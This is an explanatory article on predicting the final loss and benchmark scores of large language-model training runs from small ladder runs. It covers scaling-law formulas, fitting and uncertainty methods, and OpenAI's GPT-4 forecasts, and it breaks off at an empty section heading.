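# Forecasting the Final Loss and Benchmark Scores of Large Training Runs from Small Runs

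## What does it mean to forecast a training run from smaller ones?

Forecasting a training run means predicting how well a large AI model will perform before it is trained. The developer trains a series of small models (the ladder runs), measures each one, fits a curve to the measurements and extends the curve to the size of the planned model (the target run). Researchers call the fitted formula a scaling law. The practice developed around large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, where the target run may use hundreds or thousands of times more computation than any ladder run. The curve can predict the target run only if the small and large runs share a recipe, meaning the same data, design and training procedure, or settings that change with size according to a rule.

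Developers use the method to forecast loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

### Loss, compute and scores

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pre-training, the developer sets the parameters by running an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. Any later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, is called post-training. Meta pre-trained the largest of its openly released Llama 3 models, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

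Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gives the true token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat). If the probability is always one quarter, the loss is 1.39. Lower is better, but loss can't reach zero because many words could follow a phrase like "She opened the". Many scaling laws therefore include a constant, called the irreducible loss, that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. Developers measure loss on held-out text, which they kept out of training, because a model can do well on passages it has memorised.

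Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that a run uses. For a dense transformer, the standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives this by counting the operations per token. The forward pass takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, so the total is about 6N per token.

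For the largest Llama 3 model the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10²⁵, and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵. It can be rougher than that. The model card for Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of a set of research models from an open project called Marin, lists 6.7 billion parameters, 7 billion tokens and a budget of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, where the rule gives 2.8 × 10²⁰. (Among other things, the rule leaves out the part of the cost that grows with the length of text the model reads at once.)

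It is hard to tell from a model's loss what the model can do, so developers also test it on benchmarks. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. In HumanEval, the model writes short Python functions, and the score is a pass rate, the probability that one sampled program solves the problem. Both benchmarks grade each answer only as right or wrong, which discards some information about the model's probabilities. For example, a model's probability for the correct option on a multiple-choice question can rise from 5% to 24% without changing its accuracy, as long as some wrong option remains more probable.

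### Why developers forecast

A developer can train dozens of versions of a small model and keep the best, but this isn't possible with a run that occupies a whole data centre for months. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the infeasibility of extensively tuning the large model as the main reason for building training software that behaves predictably across sizes. A forecast also tests the engineering, because a final loss well above the predicted value means there is an error in either the forecast or the run.

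Hestness, Narang and colleagues give an early example in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). As the training sets grew, their language models' loss exceeded the expected curve by more and more, so they looked for bad settings. Raising the batch size (how much text goes into each update of the parameters) and the learning rate (how big each update is) usually closed much of the gap.

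Another reason to forecast is financial. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from Anthropic, that scaling laws "de-risk investments" because a company can work out the cost of reaching a given loss and compare it with what the model might earn. They also warn that loss can improve smoothly while particular skills change abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version scored 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%.

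That warning matters when forecasts are used for safety. OpenAI writes that having a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. But someone preparing for a dangerous skill needs a forecast of that skill, which a good forecast of average loss may not provide.

Forecasts also settle design questions. The same compute can go into a bigger model that sees fewer tokens or a smaller one that sees more, and the split that gives the lowest loss is the compute-optimal one. Meta used scaling laws to choose a size for its largest model that was close to this optimum. It chose training data in a similar way: it trained several small models on one mixture of sources, predicted how a large model would do on that mixture, and repeated the exercise with other mixtures. It then trained a larger model on the winning candidate as a check. The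 final mixture was about half general knowledge and a quarter mathematics and reasoning, with code and non-English text making up the rest. (Choosing between mixtures is an easier job than forecasting a number, because a forecast that is 5% too low for every mixture still ranks them correctly.)

By 2026 the practice had become policy at some companies. Microsoft AI's report on its model MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) states that every decision must be testable through "data-driven ladders", along with other experiments and evaluations. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, 2025), a release from the research institute Ai2, describes many small models and datasets behind the scenes at every AI lab. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments now account for more of the cost of developing a model than the final training run does.

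### The early results

Lourie and colleagues trace research on how models improve with more data to 1993. Modern work starts with Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, who trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of their training data, each roughly twice as large as the last. In every case, they found a range of dataset sizes over which error fell as a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data multiplied the error by the same factor. For models that predict the next word, that factor was about 0.96.

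Theory had mostly suggested that error would fall much faster as data increased. Error is usually written as proportional to the amount of data raised to a negative exponent. Theorists had derived exponents of −0.5 or −1, but Hestness and colleagues measured values between −0.07 and −0.35, which they could not explain. They also found that a better model design shifted the line down without making it steeper. No known theory supplies the slope of the line, so a forecaster needs ladder runs to measure it.

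Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size into one formula. At its core, leaving out a correction for models so small that they are close to guessing, it reads

error ≈ a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

where n is the amount of data, m the number of parameters and c the irreducible part; the fit supplies all the other letters. They then tried to extrapolate with it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they fitted the formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count and an eighth of the images, and predicted the error of everything larger. The predictions were off by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. A similar test on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, gave 0.5% and 1.7%. (They defined the errors with a sign, so that overshoots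 and undershoots can cancel in the average. The standard deviations are the safer guide.)

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, concentrated on language and went much further in scale, with models from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. They found separate power laws for parameters, data and compute, some holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5% when data was plentiful. Their exponent for compute, 0.050, implies that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. They saw no sign of the trend flattening at the top of their range, though they noted that it must eventually.

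### How far, and how early

A forecast's extrapolation factor is the compute of the target run divided by the compute of the largest run used in the fit. In the ImageNet test by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the factor reached about 128 for the largest model on the full data (16 times the parameters and 8 times the images). It was 10,000 for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss.

The factor matters because a small error in the fitted slope causes a larger error in the predicted loss the further the fit is extrapolated. Suppose the true exponent is 0.050 and the fit gives 0.055, with the two curves agreeing at the largest ladder run. The predicted loss is then 1.1% too low at a factor of 10, 3.4% too low at 1,000, and 4.5% too low at 10,000.

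Published extrapolation factors can't always be compared directly. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) uses a "scale-up factor" that compares model sizes but not data. If data grows in proportion to model size, a scale-up factor of 10 is an extrapolation factor of about 100. Sources can also give different factors for the same set of runs. Marin's Delphi models, which include the 6.7-billion-parameter model above, include 81 small runs and a largest run of 10²³ FLOPs. Marin Community puts the factor at 300, *Meta Models* (2026) gives 333, and the compute range in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) implies 275.

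How much a successful forecast proves also depends on when it was made. The strongest evidence is a forecast registered before anyone could know the outcome. Marin Community reports that its pre-registered forecast for Delphi came within 0.2% of the largest run's final loss. Choshen and colleagues found that one can generally estimate a run's final loss about a third of the way through, so a prediction made mid-run may draw on little more than the run itself.

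In a backtest, the large run already exists, but the analyst leaves it out of the fit and then checks the prediction against it. *Ambiguous Fits* does this with Delphi, fitting scaling laws to the 81 small runs and holding out the seven large ones. *Meta Models* uses the same split to test a different prediction method. Its average error on the seven large runs is 0.0093 nats, about half the 0.0182 nats of the Delphi team's prior forecast. The backtest is still weaker evidence of an ability to forecast, because the results of the seven runs were already available.

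In a backtest, the formula is fitted without the large run's result, but the person choosing the formula can see that result. That person always has choices to make, such as which of the smallest runs to exclude, whether the curve should have an irreducible loss, and which held-out text the forecast should cover. Each choice changes the prediction, sometimes by a lot. In *Meta Models*, leaving out one step (first subtracting the prediction of a standard scaling law) raises the error from 0.0093 to 0.053. Nothing suggests that anyone chose that step by looking at the result, but readers have to take this on trust, which a registered forecast would not require.

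The problem can arise even when the analyst is honest. If an analyst had twenty defensible ways of fitting the ladder runs, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of landing within 0.2% of the truth, at least one would land there 88% of the time, and the analyst would be inclined to believe and publish that one. Fits to the same runs are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. Choosing which forecasts, subsets, metrics or fits to show after seeing how they turned out is called post-selection. Registration stops a forecaster from adjusting a fit to the answer, but a company could still register ten forecasts in private and publish only the three that came true, so public registration is more useful.

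A large advantage of backtests is that researchers can run hundreds of them. Choshen and colleagues gathered data on 485 models, estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws and concluded that an error of about 4% is the best one can typically expect. They also tested a simple baseline, which predicts that the large model will be no better than the best small one, and its error was mostly above 10%. A single registered forecast can be right by luck, and it doesn't show how large the error usually is.

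The weakest evidence is a curve fitted to results that already include the large run. It usefully shows that a smooth formula can describe those results, but it is not a forecast, because the large run's result was used to fit it. Much of the older literature offers this kind of evidence. In MIT's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, a researcher describes most earlier work as asking what could be said "post-hoc" about models that had already been trained.

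OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its pass rate on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth. Meta reported in 2024 that it had predicted its largest Llama 3 model's score on a benchmark in two stages. It used compute to predict answer log-likelihood, which is the log-probability that a model gives to a question's correct answer, and then used answer log-likelihood to predict accuracy.

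## How is a large run's final loss extrapolated from small runs?

OpenAI and Meta both started with a ladder of small runs. To predict a loss from such a ladder, a developer fixes a recipe, decides how settings such as the learning rate change with size, trains the runs, finds the best model size for each compute budget, fits a formula and extends it to the target run. A careful developer also estimates how far off the forecast might be. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out in *Ambiguous Fits* that researchers have worked hard on the early steps but largely treated the fitting as routine, although it can change the forecast a great deal.

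### Fixing the recipe

A fitted curve describes only one recipe. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) include in the recipe the model architecture, training data, optimizer (the rule that turns the model's errors into parameter changes), learning-rate schedule, batch size, and the procedure for choosing these settings.

In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models for a scaling law they call Farseer. Every model in the main set was trained on the same mixture of web text, mathematics and code, using the same tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. In every run, the learning rate rose for the first 2,000 updates and then fell along a cosine curve to the same final value.

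A developer who changes the training data may not have to start again, though. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that if two models have the same size and see the same number of tokens, but from different datasets, then

L₁ ≈ K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

where L₀ and L₁ are the losses on the old and new datasets, E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses, and K and κ come from a fit. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, one of them all code, and checked the relation on models with 20 times the compute of the largest fitted runs. It extrapolated well. With as few as eight runs on a new dataset, it also predicted losses much better than a scaling law fitted to those eight runs alone.

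Some settings can't stay fixed because their best values depend on the size of the run. One solution is to fit scaling laws for these settings too. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (Zhang, Wen and Ma, 2026) describes rules from an open project, StepLaw, in which the best learning rate is a constant times a power of N (parameters) times a power of D (training tokens), and the best batch size depends on D alone. Another solution, μP, rescales the network so that a learning rate tuned on a small model still works on a larger one. Zhang and colleagues note that μP doesn't directly cover longer training and offers little help with other settings. If the rule is bad, the target run will be worse tuned than the ladder runs and its loss will be above the curve.

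The learning-rate schedule needs particular care, because much of the late improvement in loss comes from lowering the learning rate over the course of a run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the schedule should match the length of the run. If a developer plans a run of 130 billion tokens and reads off the loss after 30 billion, that loss will be higher than the final loss of a run planned for 30 billion, because the learning rate is still high. Hoffmann and colleagues say this explains part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues about how large models should be. Training a separate model for every length takes a lot of compute, so Bryant and Liu used a method that needs less in most of their own experiments. They kept the learning rate constant in one long run and branched off short "cooldowns" at several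 points, lowering the learning rate in each to get a proper final loss.

### How many ladder runs, and how large?

Choshen and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, having fitted about 1,000 scaling laws to published models. They call five models "a safe bet" for fitting a scaling law, and those models can be small. Adding more models tended to reduce the error, even when the extra models were no bigger than the others.

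Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters, can differ in loss by up to about 4%. With only four or five small runs, one with an unlucky seed can distort the whole fitted curve. Choshen and colleagues found that cross-validation (leaving out each model in turn and predicting it from the rest) doesn't reveal which one it is. They recommend spending the budget on more model sizes rather than on repeated runs of each size, since this averages out the variation between seeds and covers more of the curve.

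Larger ladder runs can also improve the forecast because they shorten the extrapolation, but adding a larger model has sometimes made it worse. For GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Meta's OPT, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest model's loss to within 10%. In the Pythia family, the smallest models were useless for prediction, but slightly larger ones could predict the loss of a model 34 times their size.

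Their most surprising advice is to fit to losses from checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) throughout each run, not only to the final losses. This greatly improved the forecasts. The exception is the start of training, when loss is erratic. For model families such as OPT and Pythia, the error could exceed 15% with all the data, but fell to between 4% and 10% when losses from the first 10 billion tokens were excluded.

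Fitting to mid-run losses seems to contradict Hoffmann and colleagues, who warn against it. Choshen and colleagues concede that the practice is "unprincipled" and say only that it works on the models they collected. It may work there because their errors are rarely below 4%. At that level, the benefit of many extra points probably outweighs the harm from losses that are a little too high. A developer aiming for 0.5% error has more reason to worry about the learning-rate schedule.

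They also tried forecasting with almost no ladder, borrowing the constants that govern model size from another family's scaling law. In this way they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1%, using only checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter version. The same method failed badly on OPT, missing the loss of the 175-billion-parameter model by 15% when starting from the 30-billion one and by 37% when starting from the 8.7-billion one.

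Other people trained all of these models for other purposes, sometimes with inconsistent code. The 4% is therefore a reasonable expectation when forecasting from existing models like these, but a pessimistic one when a developer has built a ladder of small runs for forecasting.

### Finding the best size for each budget

To find the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens, developers pick a compute budget, train models of several sizes with exactly that budget each, and plot final loss against model size. The resulting fixed-compute curve, or IsoFLOP curve, is U-shaped. Loss is higher on the left because the models are too small to learn much more, and higher on the right because they have seen too little text.

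Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of different sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size and took its lowest point as the best size. A power law fitted to the nine best sizes gave N ∝ C^0.49, where N is the best model size and C is compute, so ten times the compute calls for a model about three times as large and about three times as many tokens. By this fit, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was four times too large for its compute. They trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

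Real valleys are usually asymmetrical, so the lowest point of a symmetrical parabola lands slightly to one side of the true minimum. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, show that this happens even with no noise in the data. The error is worse if the developer has trained models mostly on one side of the valley, which is easy to do because nobody knows in advance where the bottom is. They recovered the Llama 3 data points from a figure that Meta published, and found that the parabola method gives a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of a loss formula does. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million.

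The mistake matters less to someone forecasting the loss than to someone paying for the run, because the loss changes little near its minimum. The developer now has a list of budgets and the lowest loss achieved at each.

### Fitting the formula

The usual formula for such a list is

L(C) = aC^b + c

where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. The first term is the part of the loss that more compute can remove. This works if the target run will also be compute-optimal. Developers who want to vary size and data separately use what researchers call the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted and which has the same form as the core of Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula:

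L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is a penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is a penalty for training on finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Besiroglu and colleagues, gives to extra decimal places, are

L(N,D) = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

For Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) this gives 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.921. For Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) it gives 1.693 + 0.053 + 0.221 = 1.967. Gopher's larger size lowers the second term, but its smaller dataset raises the third by more.

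Along the compute-optimal path, the Chinchilla formula becomes aC^b + c, with c = E and b = −αβ/(α+β). This is because, for a fixed compute budget C = 6ND, the loss-minimizing N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and both penalties then shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the constants above, b is about −0.155.

A computer searches for the constants that make the predicted losses match the measured ones as closely as possible. Hoffmann and colleagues compare the logarithms of the losses, so that a 1% miss counts the same whether the loss is high or low. They score each miss with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the miss up to about 0.1% and only linearly beyond that, which limits the effect of any one bad run. The search algorithm (L-BFGS) improves a starting guess step by step and can stop before reaching the best fit, so they run it from a grid of 4,500 starting guesses and keep the best result.

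The data often determine the curve much more precisely than the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to 240 of the original runs and got 2,085 for B, with a standard error of 1,293, compared with Hoffmann and colleagues' 411. A larger B with a larger β gives almost the same curve over the range of the data. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the best constants also change with the Huber loss threshold.

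Czech and colleagues simplify the search. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds those three exactly, leaving only two numbers to search over instead of five. This removes the risk of a bad search, but it doesn't help if the runs in the ladder fit two curves about equally well.

### A worked example

In an invented example, suppose a recipe's true loss is L = 1.7 + 1.5·C^(−0.1), where C is compute in units of the smallest run. A developer trains ladder runs at C = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and wants to predict the loss at 1,000,000, an extrapolation factor of 1,000. The table compares the true curve with two wrong curves that both pass exactly through the first and last ladder runs.

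| Compute | True loss | Power law with no constant | Curve with a constant of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.200 | 3.200 | 3.200 |
| 10 | 2.891 | 2.928 | 2.901 |
| 100 | 2.646 | 2.679 | 2.655 |
| 1,000 | 2.452 | 2.452 | 2.452 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.077 | 1.879 | 2.033 |

The four true losses are enough to get the right answer. They fall by 0.309, then 0.245, then 0.195, so each drop is 79% of the one before. If the next three drops shrink by the same ratio, the loss reaches 2.077. Fitting the three-constant formula does the same calculation.

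A power law with no constant assumes that the loss falls by the same percentage each time C is multiplied by the same factor. It misses the two middle runs by only 1.3%, but its forecast is 9.5% too low. At about C = 13 million, its predicted loss falls below 1.7, which is impossible. A developer could catch this mistake on a log-log plot, because both middle runs lie below the fitted line, the pattern expected when a straight line is fitted to a curve that flattens.

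The last column is more worrying. Its constant is 1.5 instead of the correct 1.7, and its forecast is 2.1% too low. But it misses the middle runs by only 0.3%, and a different random seed could easily change the loss by that much. With four noisy runs, a developer is unlikely to be able to distinguish it from the true curve.

An error of 2.1% is large in terms of compute, because most of a large model's loss is irreducible and the rest falls slowly. At C = 1,000,000, only 0.377 of the loss of 2.077 is still removable. A final loss 0.2% above the true curve is what the curve gives with 1.12 times less compute. A loss 1% too high corresponds to 1.7 times less compute, and one 4% too high to about 7 times less. Reaching the forecast in the last column would take 3.5 times the planned compute, and reaching the forecast from the power law with no constant would take about 1,750 times.

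For small errors, multiplying the percentage error in loss by L/(|b|·(L − c)) gives the equivalent percentage of compute. In the invented example the multiplier is 10 × 2.077/0.377, or about 55, which is realistic because Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give about the same value at Chinchilla's scale. A forecast within 1% of the true loss can therefore be off by the equivalent of half the compute. The parabola error is mild for forecasting because wasting 6.5% of the compute would raise the loss in this example by about 0.1%.

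### Attaching an uncertainty

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast's range in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the small runs, and that having to estimate the irreducible loss widens it further.

The common way to get error bars is the bootstrap. The developer draws a random sample of the ladder runs, refits the formula, repeats this a hundred times or more and looks at how much the answers vary. It is easy to get wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval only about 0.001 wide for the exponent that sets model size in their formula fit, which Besiroglu and colleagues thought implausible. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the calculation with data recovered from the original figure and gets a width of about 0.045. The narrow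 interval comes back if each refit starts from the solution for the full data, and not from scratch, so this common shortcut is a likely explanation. (The best estimate of the exponent, about 0.5, hardly moved.)

A correct bootstrap can still mislead, because each refit returns a single curve and leaves out others that match the data equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four published ladders, including Llama 3's and Delphi's, and then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. The compute required to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. In the worked example above, a factor of 14 corresponds to about 5% of the loss.

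Part of that spread comes from poor searching. The standard method's fits had a mismatch 2% to 180% larger than the smallest possible, so many other curves could fit equally well. But even a perfect search wouldn't remove the problem. On an artificial ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that both came within 1% of the best possible fit but differed by a factor of 75 in compute. Their algorithm divides the possible constants into boxes, proves that most boxes can't contain a good fit, and reports the highest and lowest forecasts among the rest. These are extremes, not a probability range, so the typical forecast should be considerably better than the spread suggests.

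None of this covers the possibility that the formula itself is wrong. Bryant and Liu propose conformal prediction, which sets the interval's width from the fitted formula's errors on runs outside the fit. This seems to give a more realistic interval, though those runs are usually much closer to the ladder than the target run is.

### Better formulas

The Chinchilla formula fits existing data better than it extrapolates. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that it matched all of Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-compute runs well when fitted to them. When they held out the largest runs, leaving a 50-fold gap in compute, the predictions were visibly worse. On their own models, the formula extrapolated successfully across compute gaps of up to about 20-fold, but its predictions deteriorated quickly from about 100-fold.

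Farseer tries to fix one suspicious feature of the formula. The term B/D^β doesn't contain N, so doubling the data should lower the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Li and colleagues checked this by subtracting the loss at one amount of data from the loss at 1.41 times less data, which cancels everything that depends on model size alone. The difference followed a power law in D, as expected, but it also depended on N. They therefore let the data term change with size:

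L(N,D) = U(N) + B(N)/D^(A(N))

where U, B and A are smooth functions of N with three constants each. In their fit, the data exponent A(N) falls from about 0.31 for a model with a billion parameters to about 0.14 for one with 25 billion.

Farseer predicted the loss of six models outside the range of its fit with an average error of 0.50%, against 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. The paper measures loss in bits per character, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The largest model had 25.1 billion parameters, which the paper describes as more than an order of magnitude beyond the fitted range, and the error on it was 0.47%. Adding ladder runs to the fit, which raised the largest fitted size from 1.9 to 5.4 billion parameters, cut the error on a 6.4-billion-parameter model from 0.6% to 0.06%.

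This is good evidence, and Bryant and Liu reproduced Farseer's advantage at long range. But estimating Farseer's nine constants takes many runs, and the project used about 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Also, with the published constants, U(N) keeps shrinking towards zero as N grows, which implies there is no irreducible loss. This can't be right in the limit, so the formula is unsuitable for forecasting arbitrarily large models.

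Li and Maddison's Noisy Quadratic System starts from a simplified picture of training. Imagine a bowl with infinitely many directions, some steep and some nearly flat, and a ball that takes noisy steps towards the bottom. A model with N parameters can move in only the N steepest directions. More updates take it further down, and larger batches make the steps less noisy. The predicted loss is the ball's expected height after K updates:

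loss = irreducible loss + directions the model lacks + distance still to go + noise from small batches

The sizes of the last three terms follow from assuming power laws for the steepness of the directions, the starting distances and the noise. The full formula has seven constants to fit. The Chinchilla formula has rough equivalents of every term except the noise term, and it can't predict the effect of changing the batch size.

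They fitted both to runs of at most 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs and predicted runs of up to 6 × 10¹⁹, about 1,000 times more. The scores they report imply a typical error of roughly 2.5% for the Noisy Quadratic System and 9% for the Chinchilla formula. The Chinchilla formula had fitted the small runs better, so a developer who chose on that basis would have picked the formula that predicted the large runs less accurately. Even an error of 2.5% corresponds to a large difference in compute. The models were also very small, with a context length of 128 tokens, and Llama 3's training run used about 600,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the test.

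Zhang and colleagues go furthest, using a language model instead of a formula to correct the Chinchilla prediction. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, to read a full description of a training run (number of layers, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and so on) and output the correction. The training set was 3,225 public runs of models under 430 million parameters. They tested it on 1,109 runs of larger models, which used up to ten times more compute than any run in the training set. Its average error was 0.017 nats on one collection of runs and 0.022 on the other, compared with 0.024 and 0.044 for the Chinchilla formula.

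The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. Many of the test runs had deliberately poor settings, and the Chinchilla formula couldn't predict their losses accurately because it gives one prediction for each combination of size and data, based on the best run available. A target run should be well tuned, so a forecaster would gain less from the method than this comparison implies. The method is more useful for choosing settings, where it roughly matched rules designed for the purpose, although it tended to suggest learning rates that were too high for the larger models. Zhang and colleagues call it a proof of concept and don't expect it to work on a completely new architecture or dataset without further training.

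Bryant and Liu propose a formula with eight constants that adds a penalty for overfitting (memorising the training data) and can handle repeated data. They compared it with five others, including Farseer and the Chinchilla formula, by holding out the runs with the most compute or the most data in nine sets of experiments. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons. The Chinchilla formula's error on the high-compute runs ranged from about 2% to 10% across the five language-model datasets, so the choice of ladder can matter as much as the choice of formula.

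## What did OpenAI predict about GPT-4, and how close was it?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that includes two forecasts, one of the model's final loss on a body of computer code and one of its pass rate on part of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. Both forecasts look accurate in the report's plots, but OpenAI gave no numerical error for either, and the HumanEval plot covers only 23 problems.

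The forecasts came out of a long engineering project. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had rebuilt all of its training software over two years, tried it out on GPT-3.5 as a "test run", and fixed some bugs before training GPT-4. It called GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict ahead of time. (That suggests it couldn't do this for GPT-3.5, though it doesn't mention whether it tried.)

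### The loss forecast

OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to the losses of small models trained with the same methodology as GPT-4. The largest used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Judging by the plot's axis, the smallest used about a ten-billionth, so the small models spanned about six orders of magnitude of compute and the forecast extrapolated four more.

The held-out text came from OpenAI's internal codebase, which the company describes as a large, convenient dataset that wasn't in the training set. Private code seems a sensible choice, since copies of public text often end up in training data. But nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement, and the loss forecast covers only code. OpenAI published no loss forecast for ordinary prose or mathematics.

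OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started and used no partial results from it. If the account is right, this was a genuine forecast, and it extrapolated by a factor of 10,000, far more than most of the backtests described above.

The forecast's accuracy is harder to determine. OpenAI writes only that the fitted curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy". In the plot, GPT-4 sits on the curve at roughly 1.2 bits per word (0.83 nats). The vertical axis runs from 1 to 6 bits, so most readers wouldn't notice a gap of 0.05 bits, which is 1% of the axis's height but about 4% of GPT-4's loss. Readers therefore can't tell from the plot whether the forecast was as close as Marin's for Delphi or only about as close as those Choshen and colleagues made from existing models. That difference is large in terms of compute, but calculating it requires the fitted values of b and c,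 which OpenAI didn't publish.

### The law for coding problems

For HumanEval, OpenAI found that small models approximately followed the relationship

−E_P[log(pass rate(C))] = α·C^(−k)

Here pass rate(C) is the pass rate on a single problem for a model trained with compute C. The logarithm turns a pass rate of 1 into 0, and a pass rate of 0.01 into −4.6. E_P is the average over a set of problems P, and the minus sign makes the result positive, so lower is better, as with loss. The constants α and k come from the fit. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the left-hand side by 10^k. The plot measures compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so C = 1 for GPT-4, and α is the forecast of the left-hand side for that model.

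Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that the left-hand side is 3.2 for a model with a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and 1.6 for one with a thousandth, which correspond to typical pass rates of 4% and 20%. The value halves when compute increases a hundredfold, so k is about 0.15. A further thousandfold increase, to GPT-4's full compute, lowers the value to 0.57, for a typical pass rate of 57%.

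If the true k were 10% larger, the pass rate would be 60%, so a small error in the slope wouldn't change the forecast much. The forecast depends more on whether the law keeps holding. Unlike the loss formula, the pass-rate formula has no constant term, so it implies that with enough compute a model would solve every problem in P on every attempt.

The logarithm also causes trouble when a small model rarely solves a problem. Suppose its true pass rate is 0.1%. If a developer samples 100 programs, there is a 90% chance that all of them fail, which makes the estimated pass rate zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such problem makes the average for the whole set infinite. OpenAI therefore applied the law only to problems and models for which, given a large sample budget, every model solves every problem at least once.

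This excludes the problems that matter most to someone worried about new abilities. If a small model has never solved a problem, its result on that problem can't be included in the fit, so the law can't be used to predict that a larger model will start solving it. OpenAI hypothesizes that the relationship holds for every problem in HumanEval. That may be true, but a fit that needs at least one success from every model can't test it on the hardest problems.

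### Mean log pass rate is not the headline score

HumanEval's headline score is the ordinary average of the pass rates, which can be very different from the mean log pass rate that the law predicts. On a benchmark with two problems, a model that solves one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time has a headline score of 50%. Its mean log pass rate is (−0.105 − 2.303)/2 = −1.204, which corresponds to a pass rate of only 30% (the geometric mean, which gives more weight to failures on hard problems). Another model that solves both problems 30% of the time has the same mean log pass rate but a headline score of 30%.

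So even a perfect forecast of mean log pass rate doesn't determine the headline score. GPT-4 scored 67.0%, up from 48.1% for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI published no forecast of that score.

Sorting problems by difficulty, as OpenAI did, makes the two averages more similar. Pass rates of 0.5 and 0.7 have an ordinary average of 0.6, and their mean log corresponds to 0.59. Sorting probably also helps the fit, because problems of similar difficulty are more likely to improve at similar rates. If two problems follow power laws with different exponents, their average doesn't follow a power law, because the problem that improves more slowly makes up a growing share of the average. A straight line fitted to the small models on a log-log plot would then predict too much improvement.

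### Which problems the published forecast covers

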